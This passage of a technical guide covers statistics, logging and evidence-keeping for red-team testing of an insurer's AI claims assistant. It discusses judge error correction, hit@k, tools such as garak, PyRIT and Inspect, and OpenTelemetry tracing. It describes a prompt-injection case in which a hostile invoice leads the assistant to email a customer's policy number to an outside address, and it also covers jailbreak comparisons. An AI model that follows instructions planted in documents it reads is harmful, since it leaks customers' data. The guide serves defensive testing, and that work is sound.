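observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

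true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer, that is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. The estimated numbers of replies are:

| | Real hits | Harmless replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 111 | 69 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 1,308 | 1,320 |
| Total | 123 | 1,377 | 1,500 |

About 69 of the 180 flags are false, even though the judge is right about 95% of harmless replies, because there are eleven times as many harmless replies as hits. One person could read all 180 flagged replies in an hour and a half and remove the false ones. That would not find the 12 hits the judge missed, which are among the other 1,320 replies that nobody has read.

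Schwinn and colleagues correct the observed rate more simply, by multiplying it by the judge's precision. Here the precision is 111/180, or 62%, which gives 7.4%. This is lower than 8.2% because it ignores the hits the judge missed. Precision also changes with the number of real hits. If the insurer fixed most of the weaknesses, the same judge would be less precise on the next run, because false flags would make up a larger share of its flags.

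*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55 each, the denominator is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. The corrected rate can also be negative. If the insurer's judge flagged only 60 replies, the formula would give −1.2%. This suggests that false flags alone could explain all 60, so someone has to read those replies.

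The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the replies under test as on the labelled ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what can happen when they differ. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Despite the equal accuracy, these figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. If the insurer changes the assistant's model and the new one writes longer or more hedged replies, the insurer should label a fresh sample before applying the old correction.

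### Repeated attempts and hit@k

An overall success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across prompts. Suppose the insurer tries five prompts five times each, and 5 of the 25 replies are hits. Each prompt may have worked once, or one prompt may have worked all five times and the others never. The success rate is 20% either way, but an attacker who can retry would succeed with any of the five prompts in the first case and with only one in the second.

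The measure hit@k captures this difference. It is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts with the same prompt succeeds, averaged over prompts. If a prompt has *n* recorded replies and *c* of them are hits, then

hit@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* that all failed. If one of a prompt's five replies is a hit, six of the ten possible pairs of replies contain no hit, so the prompt's hit@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

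| | Success rate | hit@1 | hit@2 | hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts, each with one hit in five | 20% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| One prompt with five hits, four with none | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

garak's *Reporting* describes how the scanner calculates this. With the default five replies per prompt, it reports hit@1 and hit@5, and users can add values in between. Garak leaves a prompt out of the calculation for a given *k* if it has fewer than *k* replies that a detector could score.

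Garak's formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where it measures how often at least one of several generated programs works. The paper shows that putting the observed success rate *p* into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates the answer on average. For one hit in five replies, the simpler formula gives a hit@2 of 36% instead of 40%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the formula. The replies must be independent draws for the same prompt, and *n* should be fairly large compared with *k*. Garak's default hit@5 doesn't meet the second, since *n* and *k* are both five. Each prompt therefore scores 100% if it succeeds at least once in five tries and 0% otherwise. A prompt that succeeds 20% of the time would score 100% in about two out of three runs. The average over 300 prompts is steadier, but the individual scores are too noisy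 for ranking prompts. The insurer could collect 20 replies for each of the few prompts that matter most.

Detector errors matter more for hit@5 than for the plain success rate, because one false flag in five replies is enough to count a prompt as successful. With a specificity of 0.95 and independent errors, a prompt that never works has a 1 − 0.95⁵ chance, or about 23%, of getting at least one false flag in five replies. If none of the insurer's 300 prompts ever worked, the measured hit@5 would still be about 23%, with about 68 prompts wrongly counted as successful. The insurer should calculate hit@k only after someone has read the flagged replies.

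### Confidence intervals

A success rate from a sample is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. A 95% interval comes from a method that would include the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repeated tests. If 180 of 1,500 replies are flagged, the estimated rate is 12%, and the standard calculation gives a 95% interval of 10.4% to 13.6%.

That calculation treats the 1,500 replies as independent, but they are five replies to each of 300 prompts, and a prompt that has worked once is more likely than the others to work again. In the extreme case, if all five replies to a prompt always had the same result, the repeats would add no information, and the insurer would have 300 observations, with an interval of 8.3% to 15.7%. The correct width is somewhere between that interval's and the original's. Near-identical prompts cause the same problem, so 30 paraphrases of one attack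 should count as a single group.

A cluster bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of how similar different reviews of the same scientific paper are, combines it with the correction for judge error. Adapted to the insurer, the method is:

1. Draw 300 prompts at random from the 300, allowing repeats, and keep all five replies to each.
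2. Calculate the share of those replies that the judge flagged.
3. Draw new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the limited number of labelled replies behind them.
4. Apply the correction formula.
5. Do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The third step can matter more than the size of the run. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this source of uncertainty, though it treats replies as independent. If the insurer had measured its judge on 100 hits and 100 harmless replies, the formula would give a range of about 2% to 13% around the corrected 8.2%. With 900 harmless replies instead of 100, the range would narrow to about 6% to 11%. Extra harmless examples help most because most replies in the run are harmless, so a small error in the specificity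 affects the result more than a similar error in the sensitivity.

Labelling 1,000 replies would take over eight hours, almost as long as reading an entire run. But the insurer does 250 runs a year and can reuse the measurements until it changes the judge or starts getting different kinds of replies.

Garak calculates bootstrap intervals by default once it has at least 30 results. It allows for detector errors if it has sensitivity and specificity figures for that detector, and otherwise treats the detector as perfect. Its *Reporting* page doesn't specify whether the bootstrap resamples prompts or individual replies. If it resamples replies, the intervals will usually be too narrow.

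An attack that never succeeds in testing may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Zero successes in 300 trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. At just under 1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could still expect about ten successes. A simple bootstrap cannot provide this bound, because resampling 300 failures produces only failures and gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

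The 300 trials have to be independent, so 60 prompts with five replies each don't qualify. The bound also assumes a perfect detector. A detector that misses one successful attack in ten raises the bound to about 1.1%, and one with the recall of Gao's smallest judge raises it to about 17%.

### Comparing success rates

A success rate may mean little outside the tool that produced it. In the 2024 table, four scanners attacked GPT-4o with what Brokman and colleagues classed as jailbreaks, and reported success rates of 8%, 9%, 49% and 55%. Brokman and colleagues concluded that garak's attacks were the most effective. But each scanner used its own prompts and detectors, so a high rate could also mean that the scanner's detector was more lenient.

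Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable things, and each must validly measure what it is meant to measure. They found published comparisons that failed the first condition. In one, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an older method had 31%. The new method got 392 attempts at each prompt and only the best one counted, while the older method got a single attempt. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

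Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about the same number of attempts, though a different judge scored the replies. Anyone who sells the insurer an attack tool that retries should be able to show that it beats simply repeating the plain request.

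Some comparisons fail the second condition because the prompts don't test what they are supposed to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a benchmark had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would be harmless for two.

Tools also treat errors differently. Garak excludes replies it can't score from the total. According to Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, an attack that ends in an error always has `passed` set to true, and users should check the separate `state` field instead. Counting every "pass" as a successful defence will understate the attack success rate, as in the earlier example of the expired login.

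To compare its own releases, the insurer needs the fixed prompts, detectors and number of repeats described earlier. It should also keep the same written definition of success, the same measure (a plain success rate or hit@k) and the same treatment of errors, blocked prompts and replies the detector can't score. It should measure the detector's error rates separately on each version's replies. It can replace the fixed prompts with a new random sample from the same collection.

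Garak also scores a target relative to other models. According to garak's *Calibration*, its developers run the same probes on a selection of recent models, and the relative score is how far the target is above or below their average. A model can score well because the others did badly, and its score may change when the developers update the selection. The reference scores come from models rather than finished applications, so a good relative score for the claims assistant might reflect only its input filter.

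If two tools disagree about the same assistant, the insurer can run one detector over both tools' saved replies. This removes the difference between the detectors but not the difference between the prompts. It works only if both tools kept the full text of every prompt and reply. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from existing studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

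## Capturing logs that allow a result to be reconstructed

A saved prompt and reply are enough to rescore an attempt, but not to explain it. If the claims assistant emails a stranger in one attempt out of 1,500, the developers will want to know which model answered, what it had read and what it passed to the email tool. A week later, they can find most of that only in a log.

### Four places to take a log

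The insurer can record a test in the harness, a gateway or the application, or at the model provider. A gateway, or proxy, is a server that passes the application's calls to one or more model providers.

| Where | What it can capture | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The prompt, attempt number, reply, errors and verdict | The steps inside the application |
| Gateway | The full text sent to the model, including the system prompt and retrieved passages, and the model's output | Prompts that a filter blocked earlier, and what the tools really did |
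| Application tracing | Searches, tool calls and permission checks, in order | Any step the developers didn't set up for tracing |
| Provider's records | Which model served each request, and when | The insurer's own document search and tools |

The gateway receives the model's tool request to send an email, and later the message "sent" that the application passes back to the model. Neither proves that an email was sent. The insurer needs the record from its email stub to confirm that.

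Customers usually see only part of the log data a provider holds, though that is changing. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic launched a public beta in October for exporting traces to customers' own monitoring tools. The beta covers both direct model calls and agents that Anthropic hosts.

A shared identifier joins the four logs. The harness creates one for each attempt and sends it in a request header, and the application attaches it to everything it records. OpenTelemetry, the tracing standard described below, uses the `traceparent` header for this. Each provider response also has the provider's own ID, which belongs in the same record. One attempt often has several provider IDs, because a tool call normally takes two model calls and a retry adds another.

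The identifier should never go in the prompt, because it would change the input being tested. Matching log entries by time is less reliable than matching them by identifier, since the harness may send several prompts at once and the servers' clocks may not be synchronized. Testers can also use the policy-lookup question that tests the RAMPART adapter to check the logs. Before the first real run, they should be able to find that question in every log by its ID.

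### What three harnesses save

A garak scan produces an HTML summary and two files in JSONL, a format with one JSON object per line. The report file holds the whole scan, and the hit log holds only the attempts that a detector scored as successful. Every attempt in the report has an ID and a status:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | garak has not sent the prompt |
| 1 | The target has replied, but no detector has judged the reply |
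| 2 | The attempt has both a reply and a verdict |

If a scan crashes after three hours, the attempts with status 1 still contain replies that the insurer can judge later. Garak may write an attempt to the file again when its status changes, so anyone counting attempts should count distinct IDs instead of lines. Lines of type `eval` give the results for each probe-detector pair.

The hit log is useful to reviewers but inadequate as the only saved file, because it omits every attack the detector missed. In the earlier example of a judge with 90% sensitivity, it would omit 12 of the 123 successful attacks. Garak's tool for recalculating confidence intervals writes a new file by default, but its `-w` option needs care because it overwrites the original report.

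PyRIT keeps its records in a database, which can be a local SQLite file or Azure SQL. Microsoft says each piece of a message is stored with an ID, its conversation, its position in that conversation, a time and an error status. PyRIT stores both the original prompt and the converted one. If a converter encodes a request for a payout figure in Base64, a reviewer can see both what the tester wanted and what the assistant received. A reviewer who saw only the original prompt might conclude that the assistant had understood a plain request and refused it.

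Each PyRIT score includes a written reason, the scorer's identity and the ID of the scored message. The reasons help reviewers spot a misapplied rule. But when the scorer is a judge model, the reason is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

PyRIT also gives each target, scorer, converter and attack an identifier based on a SHA-256 hash of its type, its settings and any components inside it. The hash is a 64-character fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any of these do. If the scorer's hash differs between March and April, somebody changed the scorer, and the two months' success rates may not be comparable. A separate "eval hash" ignores operational details such as the server address, so the same setup on two servers gets the same value.

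Neither hash covers the model's weights, so both stay the same if a provider replaces the model but keeps the same model name.

PyRIT's database may not be a full record of a test. According to Microsoft's reference pages, PyRIT silently skips any message piece flagged `not_in_memory`, although it can still store the score for that piece. It also computes the hash of a message's content only when code explicitly requests it. Microsoft's database guide adds that a newer version of PyRIT updates an older database's tables when it opens the database, unless the user turns this off. The insurer should therefore open a copy to keep the original unchanged.

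Inspect writes one log per evaluation task. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log includes the task and model, the generation settings, the total scores, token usage, any error, and every sample with its input, output and score. An interrupted run also leaves a log, so readers should check the `status` field before using the results. The default `.eval` format is about an eighth the size of plain JSON.

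Inspect saves the exact request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that end in an error. The log still contains the messages for the other samples, but it might be impossible to determine exactly what Inspect sent in the 900th attempt. The option `--log-model-api` saves the exact request and response for every call. For several large providers, Inspect also records the provider's request IDs, except in batch mode.

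If a reviewer corrects a score, Inspect keeps the old value along with the new one, the reviewer's name and the reason. Inspect can also produce short sample summaries for quick browsing. These leave out images and cut long metadata to about 1,000 characters, so they can't replace the full log.

Retrying or rescoring an Inspect log can also be dangerous, because it runs code that the log names. UK AISI advises doing so only with logs the user trusts. If an outside testing firm sends the insurer a log, the insurer can safely open it in the viewer, but should not retry it on a machine that holds passwords.

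### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

The harness formats cover what happened outside the application. For the inside, many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard with libraries for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one step with a start and an end. The spans for one request form a tree, and the whole tree is the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual pattern for an agent, with one span for the whole task and others below it for model calls and tool calls. For the repair invoice, the claims assistant might produce this:

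```
invoke_agent  claims-assistant
    retrieval     claim-documents
    chat          claims-model
    execute_tool  send_email
    chat          claims-model
```

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the fields in each span standard names, such as `gen_ai.request.model`. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, libraries should not record prompts, replies or tool arguments by default, because they are often large and may be sensitive, so developers have to turn on recording for them.

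| Step | Typically recorded by default | Recorded only if switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | The data source | The query, and the documents found |
| Model call | The model requested and the model that answered, sampling settings, token counts | The system prompt, messages and reply |
| Tool call | The tool's name | The arguments and the result |

A default trace would therefore show that the assistant called the email tool but not which address it used, and the call is a failure because of that address.

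Content capture alone may not record enough to reconstruct a document search. The conventions call for at least an ID and a relevance score for each document, but the text is optional. The insurer's harness deletes each hostile invoice after the attempt, so an ID logged without the text would soon refer to a document that no longer exists.

Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, recommends keeping prompts out of traces by default, which is sensible for a live service. The insurer can turn on content capture in the test environment with little risk to privacy, because every customer there is invented. For live systems that need the content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing it separately, under stricter access, and putting only a reference in the span.

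The field names may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to a new repository just for these conventions. In August 2026, TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, reported that the conventions still had "Development" status and that the new repository had no official release. Developers are using them anyway. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described experiments in which AI agents add the conventions to existing frameworks and engineers review the code.

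In the meantime, two parts of one application can use different names for the same field. Libraries built for version 1.36.0 or earlier are supposed to keep their old names until the user sets an environment variable. A detector that searches for tool arguments under the new name would find none in traces that use the old one, and could wrongly report that the assistant did nothing. The insurer should record the library versions and repeat the policy-lookup check after every upgrade.

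Several current tools can receive and display these traces:

- **Aspire Dashboard**, from Microsoft, is a free viewer that runs on a developer's own computer.
- **Sentry**, from the company of the same name, puts model and tool calls in the same trace as web requests and database queries, according to Sentry's *Agent Tracing*.
- **Instana** belongs to IBM. IBM's *Generative AI Observability* describes automatic tracing from the user's prompt through to the model and any later services.
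- **Honeycomb**, also named after its owner, can combine the traces of several agents in one view. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* reports that it supports version 1.40.0 of the conventions.

All four are mainly tools for finding faults and controlling costs, so the insurer would still need its own record of each attempt. It also makes sense to record traces with OpenTelemetry's libraries instead of a vendor's, because vendors get bought. Cisco, for example, announced in April 2026 that it intended to acquire Galileo, another well-known tracing company.

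### One complete record

The following invented record describes one attempt at the invoice attack. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Run 212, prompt 87, attempt 3 of 5 |
| Trace ID | `7c1e…` |
| Sent and received | 2 December 2026, 10:14:07.312 and 10:14:15.840 UTC |
| Application | Version 5.2.1; fake customer A logged in |
| Model requested | `claims-model` |
| Model that answered | `claims-model-2026-11-03` |
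| Provider's request IDs | `req_51`, `req_52` |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; top-p 0.95; limit of 800 tokens; no seed |
| System prompt | SHA-256 `3b0c…` |
| Customer's message | "Please summarise my repair invoice." Sent without conversion |
| Retrieved documents | Invoice 87, score 0.91, SHA-256 `a81f…`; policy wording, score 0.64, SHA-256 `e20d…` |
| Tool calls | `send_email` to `parts@shop.example`, containing customer A's policy number; permission check passed; stub returned "sent" |
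| Filters | Input passed; output passed |
| Raw response | "Your invoice covers a new bumper and two hours of labour." Stopped normally |
| Detector | Email rule, version 1.3: hit, address not on file and no approval; 10:14:16.020 UTC |
| Harness | Version 2.8; settings SHA-256 `90bd…` |
| Completeness | 5 of 5 expected spans |

The reply looks harmless. The failure is in the tool call, where the record points to two faults that need separate repairs. The model followed instructions in the invoice, and the permission check accepted an address that needed a handler's approval.

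The insurer can't recover a system prompt or a retrieved document from its hash, so it has to save each version once and file it under that hash. If the application inserts the date or the customer's name into the system prompt, the hash will differ for almost every customer and day. Hashing the fixed template and recording the inserted values separately is then more useful.

The raw response should be the text exactly as it arrived, before the adapter extracts part of it or a web page formats it. An adapter that strips links, for example, could remove the link that carried data to an attacker. Each turn in a multi-turn conversation needs its own record with the same conversation ID.

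The log records the detector's version and time separately because the insurer may judge the same response again months later. The insurer should then add the new verdict and keep the old one, as Inspect does with corrected scores.

### Replaying a run and re-running it

Replaying a run means analyzing its saved record without running the target again. The insurer can run a better detector on last month's 1,500 responses, or trace the steps that led to an email. A detector that is ordinary code will give the same result on each replay, but a judge model may give different results. Some vendors use "replay" more loosely. Sentry's "replay" of a conversation, for instance, is a readable display of the messages.

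Re-running means sending the same inputs to the live target, which produces new responses. Inspect can export a run's settings from its log to a file and start a new run from that file. Its retry command finishes an interrupted run and keeps the samples already completed. If the provider updated the model between the interruption and the retry, the new log would mix responses from two versions of the model.

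A replay can establish whether the assistant broke a rule on 2 December, and a re-run can help establish whether it still does. A failed re-run does not prove that the original finding was wrong, though people sometimes assume it does. If an attack works 20% of the time, about a third of five-attempt re-runs will fail every time.

The insurer can also combine the two by giving a live model the saved documents and tool results. This shows whether a new model would follow the same invoice, without the risk that a new search returns different passages. This method works only if the log contains the full text of every document and result.

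Testers sometimes try to make re-runs identical by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the temperature *T* controls how the software turns those scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 5 and 4. The higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and a 99.3% chance at 0.2. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software normally takes the highest-scoring token instead. This removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary.

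The same prompt can produce different outputs because computers round numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model adds up a huge number of rounded values, and the order can depend on the chip and on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. The differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if two tokens are almost tied, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

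A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used to choose tokens but doesn't fix the probabilities. Suppose the software picks "yes" whenever the random number is below the probability of "yes", and the seed always produces 0.62. If rounding makes that probability 0.6200001 in one run and 0.6199999 in the next, the same seed gives "yes" in the first run and "no" in the second. OpenTelemetry describes its seed field as making requests with the same seed only "more likely" to return the same result.

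The application also introduces differences between runs, such as a new date in the system prompt or a document added to the search index since the first run. An organisation can get much closer to identical output by running an open model on its own hardware, one request at a time and with unchanged software, but a customer of a hosted model can't control those conditions.

The insurer should keep its main tests at temperature 0.7 because customers will use the assistant at that setting. At temperature zero, the five attempts at each prompt would also be nearly identical.

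### How much space the records need

At 20 KB per record, one run of 1,500 responses takes 30 MB, and the year's 375,000 responses take 7.5 GB. That fits on a cheap memory stick, so there is little reason to save only the successful attacks.

The estimate depends on whether the log stores repeated material only once. If 8 KB of each record were the same system prompt, saving it under its hash would cut 3 GB from the total. Scanned documents take up far more space. A 2 MB invoice in every record would bring the year's total to about 750 GB. If each prompt's five attempts share an invoice, keeping one copy per run reduces that to 150 GB.

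Logs of long conversations can also grow faster than the conversations themselves, because the application sends the whole history with every model call. Suppose each call adds 4 KB. Ten calls contain 40 KB of new text, but a log that saves the full input each time takes 220 KB. With 100 calls, the figures are 400 KB and about 20 MB. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has been able to store each repeated message once. UK AISI reports that this, together with better compression, makes logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

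### How logs lose the important part

A log can be incomplete without looking incomplete, often because long text has been cut. OpenTelemetry's conventions let libraries shorten messages, which may exceed the limits of the system that stores the traces. If an attack makes the assistant write three pages and the leaked claim reference comes at the end, the shortened version won't contain the leak, and a later replay would miss it. The harness should record the length and hash of each full response so that anyone can check whether a stored copy is complete.

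Tracing libraries can also lose whole spans, because they usually hold them in memory and send them in batches. A crash or a full queue can drop some of them, and a missing span may be the tool call that mattered. The insurer can catch this by checking after each run that all 1,500 attempts have a trace and that every email in the stub's record has a matching `send_email` span. If part of a trace is missing, an apparently safe result should change to "undetermined", as it does in Microsoft's RAMPART when there is too little evidence.

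Trace sampling, which means deliberately keeping only a share of the traces to save money, causes a similar loss. If the insurer keeps a random 10% of its traces and three of its 1,500 attempts succeed, there is a 73% chance that it keeps none of the three successful ones.

A sampling rule applied when a span begins can't take into account whether an attack worked, because the model hasn't answered yet. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for sampling decisions at that point, which for a model call include the provider and the model name. Some systems wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it, which allows a rule such as "keep every trace with an email". For test runs, the insurer should switch sampling off.

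Many providers offer a general model name that they later point to a newer version. If they do this without notice, the log is complete but misleading. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, and a change in the second field shows that the model has changed. That field would also often show when a gateway has switched to a backup model because the usual one was busy.

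However, the field contains only the name the provider reports. If the provider changes the model, its safety filters or its servers but keeps the name, the log won't show the change. Requesting a dated version helps where the provider offers one. The insurer could also send a small fixed set of questions every day, several times each, and investigate if the pattern of answers shifts. A single changed answer would mean little because the output varies so much anyway.

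### Gateways that hold every key

A gateway is a convenient place to capture logs because every model call passes through it. It usually needs every provider's access keys to forward those calls, so anyone who takes control of it may get all the keys and be able to read the prompts.

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that is also available as a Python library. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and environment variables, where many programs keep their provider keys. The code then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

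PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026) confirms the attack and counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI ran the quarantine, and LiteLLM advised anyone who had upgraded within a window of more than five hours to check their systems. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

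The number of organisations that lost keys is harder to establish. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports over 2,500 affected organisations, but an AI system wrote the summary that gives this figure. The download count doesn't establish the number either, since one automated build system can download a package hundreds of times.

The LiteLLM team believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran as part of LiteLLM's release process. Test harnesses carry the same kind of risk because they often hold keys for the target, the attacker model and the judge. Some agent frameworks include LiteLLM as a dependency, so a team could have installed it without choosing to.

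PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image specified exact package versions and was not affected by the attack. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists every package with its version and hash, and points out that the output of `pip freeze` doesn't qualify because it has no hashes. It also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Either measure would have protected the insurer in March, unless it had created the lock file during those few hours.

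A second LiteLLM problem, a month later, shows that staying on an old version also carries risk. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* describes a SQL injection flaw that let an attacker with no account read the gateway's database, and possibly change it, exposing the credentials the gateway managed. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reports that attackers used the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. The flaw affected versions from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. That range includes 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended as safe after the March attack, and 1.83.0, the clean release that followed. Cooldowns therefore need an exception for security fixes, as PyPI also recommends.

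The insurer can limit the damage by giving the test gateway its own keys, with low spending limits and no access to live systems. The network rules that restrict the test environment to a short list of addresses would also have stopped the March malware from sending anything out, as long as the list named exact addresses. The rules wouldn't have protected a developer who installed the package on a laptop.

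The insurer may not need a gateway if the application's own traces include the full input and output of every model call. In that case, a gateway adds little beyond an independent copy. That copy is useful when someone doubts the application's logs, but the insurer should weigh it against running another server that holds all its keys.

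## Keeping logs as evidence: integrity, access and retention

The insurer's developers can use a log because they trust the people who made it. A regulator or a customer's lawyer may not share that trust, so for them a log becomes evidence when they are able to verify for themselves that it is complete and unaltered, and to check who produced it and when. Even then, the log may be wrong, because the methods below can't restore a tool call that the adapter dropped.

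### Protecting one run

When run 212 finishes, the insurer can protect it in six steps:

1. Compute a SHA-256 hash of every file exactly as the harness wrote it. Opening a JSON file and saving it again can change the spacing, which changes the hash even though the data is the same.
2. List the hashes in a manifest. RuleHub's *OPA Bundle Artifact Format & Verification* describes one for bundles of policy files. It gives each file's hash and size, plus a single hash of the sorted list that changes if anyone alters, adds or removes a file.
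3. Sign the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder signed that exact text.
4. Get a timestamp for the signature from an outside service.
5. Put everything in write-once storage.
6. Record every access from then on.

The first four steps need only standard command-line tools:

```
sha256sum run-212/* > manifest.txt
openssl dgst -sha256 -sign key.pem -out manifest.sig manifest.txt
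openssl ts -query -data manifest.sig -sha256 -cert -out request.tsq
curl -H "Content-Type: application/timestamp-query" \
     --data-binary @request.tsq "$TIMESTAMP_SERVICE" -o reply.tsr
```

The timestamp follows RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The insurer sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time from its own clock, signs both and returns them as a token. The authority never receives the log. The token proves that the signature existed by that time.

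The script timestamps the signature because signing certificates expire, often within a few years, and a later reader needs to know that the insurer signed while its certificate was valid. The authority's certificate expires too, so a record kept for ten years may need another timestamp during that period.

A timestamp doesn't prove that the data is recent, so the insurer can also timestamp its test plan before the run and copy the token into the first record. Nobody could have predicted the token, so the harness must have written that record after the first timestamp and before the second.

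The stamped plan also helps an auditor check that the records are complete. It gives the number of prompts and attempts, so the auditor knows to expect 1,500 records. But the insurer could still do several runs and hand over only the best one. Runs therefore need consecutive numbers, and an auditor who receives run 212 should also ask for the manifests of runs 211 and 213.

Amazon's Object Lock, which can be used for step 5, has two modes. In governance mode, an administrator with a special permission can delete a file before its retention period ends. In compliance mode, nobody can, not even the account's owner. The harness should be able to add files to the store but not delete them. NVIDIA's *Evidence ingest* describes a stricter arrangement for test results submitted by outside contributors. One program checks each signature and rejects whatever it can't verify, a separate step writes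 to the store, and the contributors never hold the store's credentials.

Step 6 may need some setting up. Amazon's activity log, for example, doesn't record reads of individual files unless the customer turns that on.

Akmon's *Verifying evidence (for auditors)*, from the documentation of a tool that records AI agents' sessions, warns that anyone who controls a file can remove its signature, and the file will still pass an integrity check. Auditors therefore have to insist on a signature and get the public key through a separate channel. cilock's *Producing an audit evidence bundle* describes an archive that includes the public keys with the evidence, which is convenient, but a forger could include a forged key in the same way.

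The insurer must hash the report before anyone uses garak's `-w` option, which overwrites the original, so that a mismatch will reveal the change. If it hashes the report only afterwards, the manifest will contain the hash of the altered version. According to garak, the option also does not update the HTML summary, so the two files may show different confidence intervals. The insurer should recalculate the intervals on a copy of the report.

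### A chain of four records

A manifest protects records only after the run is over, but a hash chain protects them as the harness writes them. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, and its own hash covers both that hash and the record's content. Here are four attempts at the invoice attack, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
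| 1 | Attempt 1: no email | `0000` | `4be1` |
| 2 | Attempt 2: no email | `4be1` | `91c7` |
| 3 | Attempt 3: emailed an outside address | `91c7` | `d05a` |
| 4 | Attempt 4: no email | `d05a` | `6f32` |

If somebody changes record 3 to "no email", anyone who recomputes its hash gets `2ee8` instead of `d05a`. If the person who made the change also replaces the stored hash, record 4 still contains `d05a`, so the mismatch moves there.

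To hide the edit completely, the editor has to put `2ee8` into record 4 and recompute that record's hash, which becomes `a914`. The chain is then consistent again. A computer could rewrite all 1,500 records this way in less than a second.

An insurer that keeps the only copy of the chain can therefore change any result. Signing doesn't prevent this, because the insurer can sign the new version with the same key. Someone outside the company can detect the change if they already have the original final hash, `6f32`. The insurer could email the final hash of each run to its auditor, which would come to 8 KB a year.

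A timestamp works in a similar way, since the old token won't match the rewritten chain. The insurer could get a new token, but it would carry a later date. If the log shows that the run ended on 2 December and the timestamp is from mid-January, the auditor should ask what happened in between.

Deleting record 4 would leave a valid chain of three. The harness should therefore write a closing record with the total number of records.

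### What a Merkle tree adds

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. If *h1* to *h4* are the hashes of the four records and H is the hash function, the root is:

```
root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )
```

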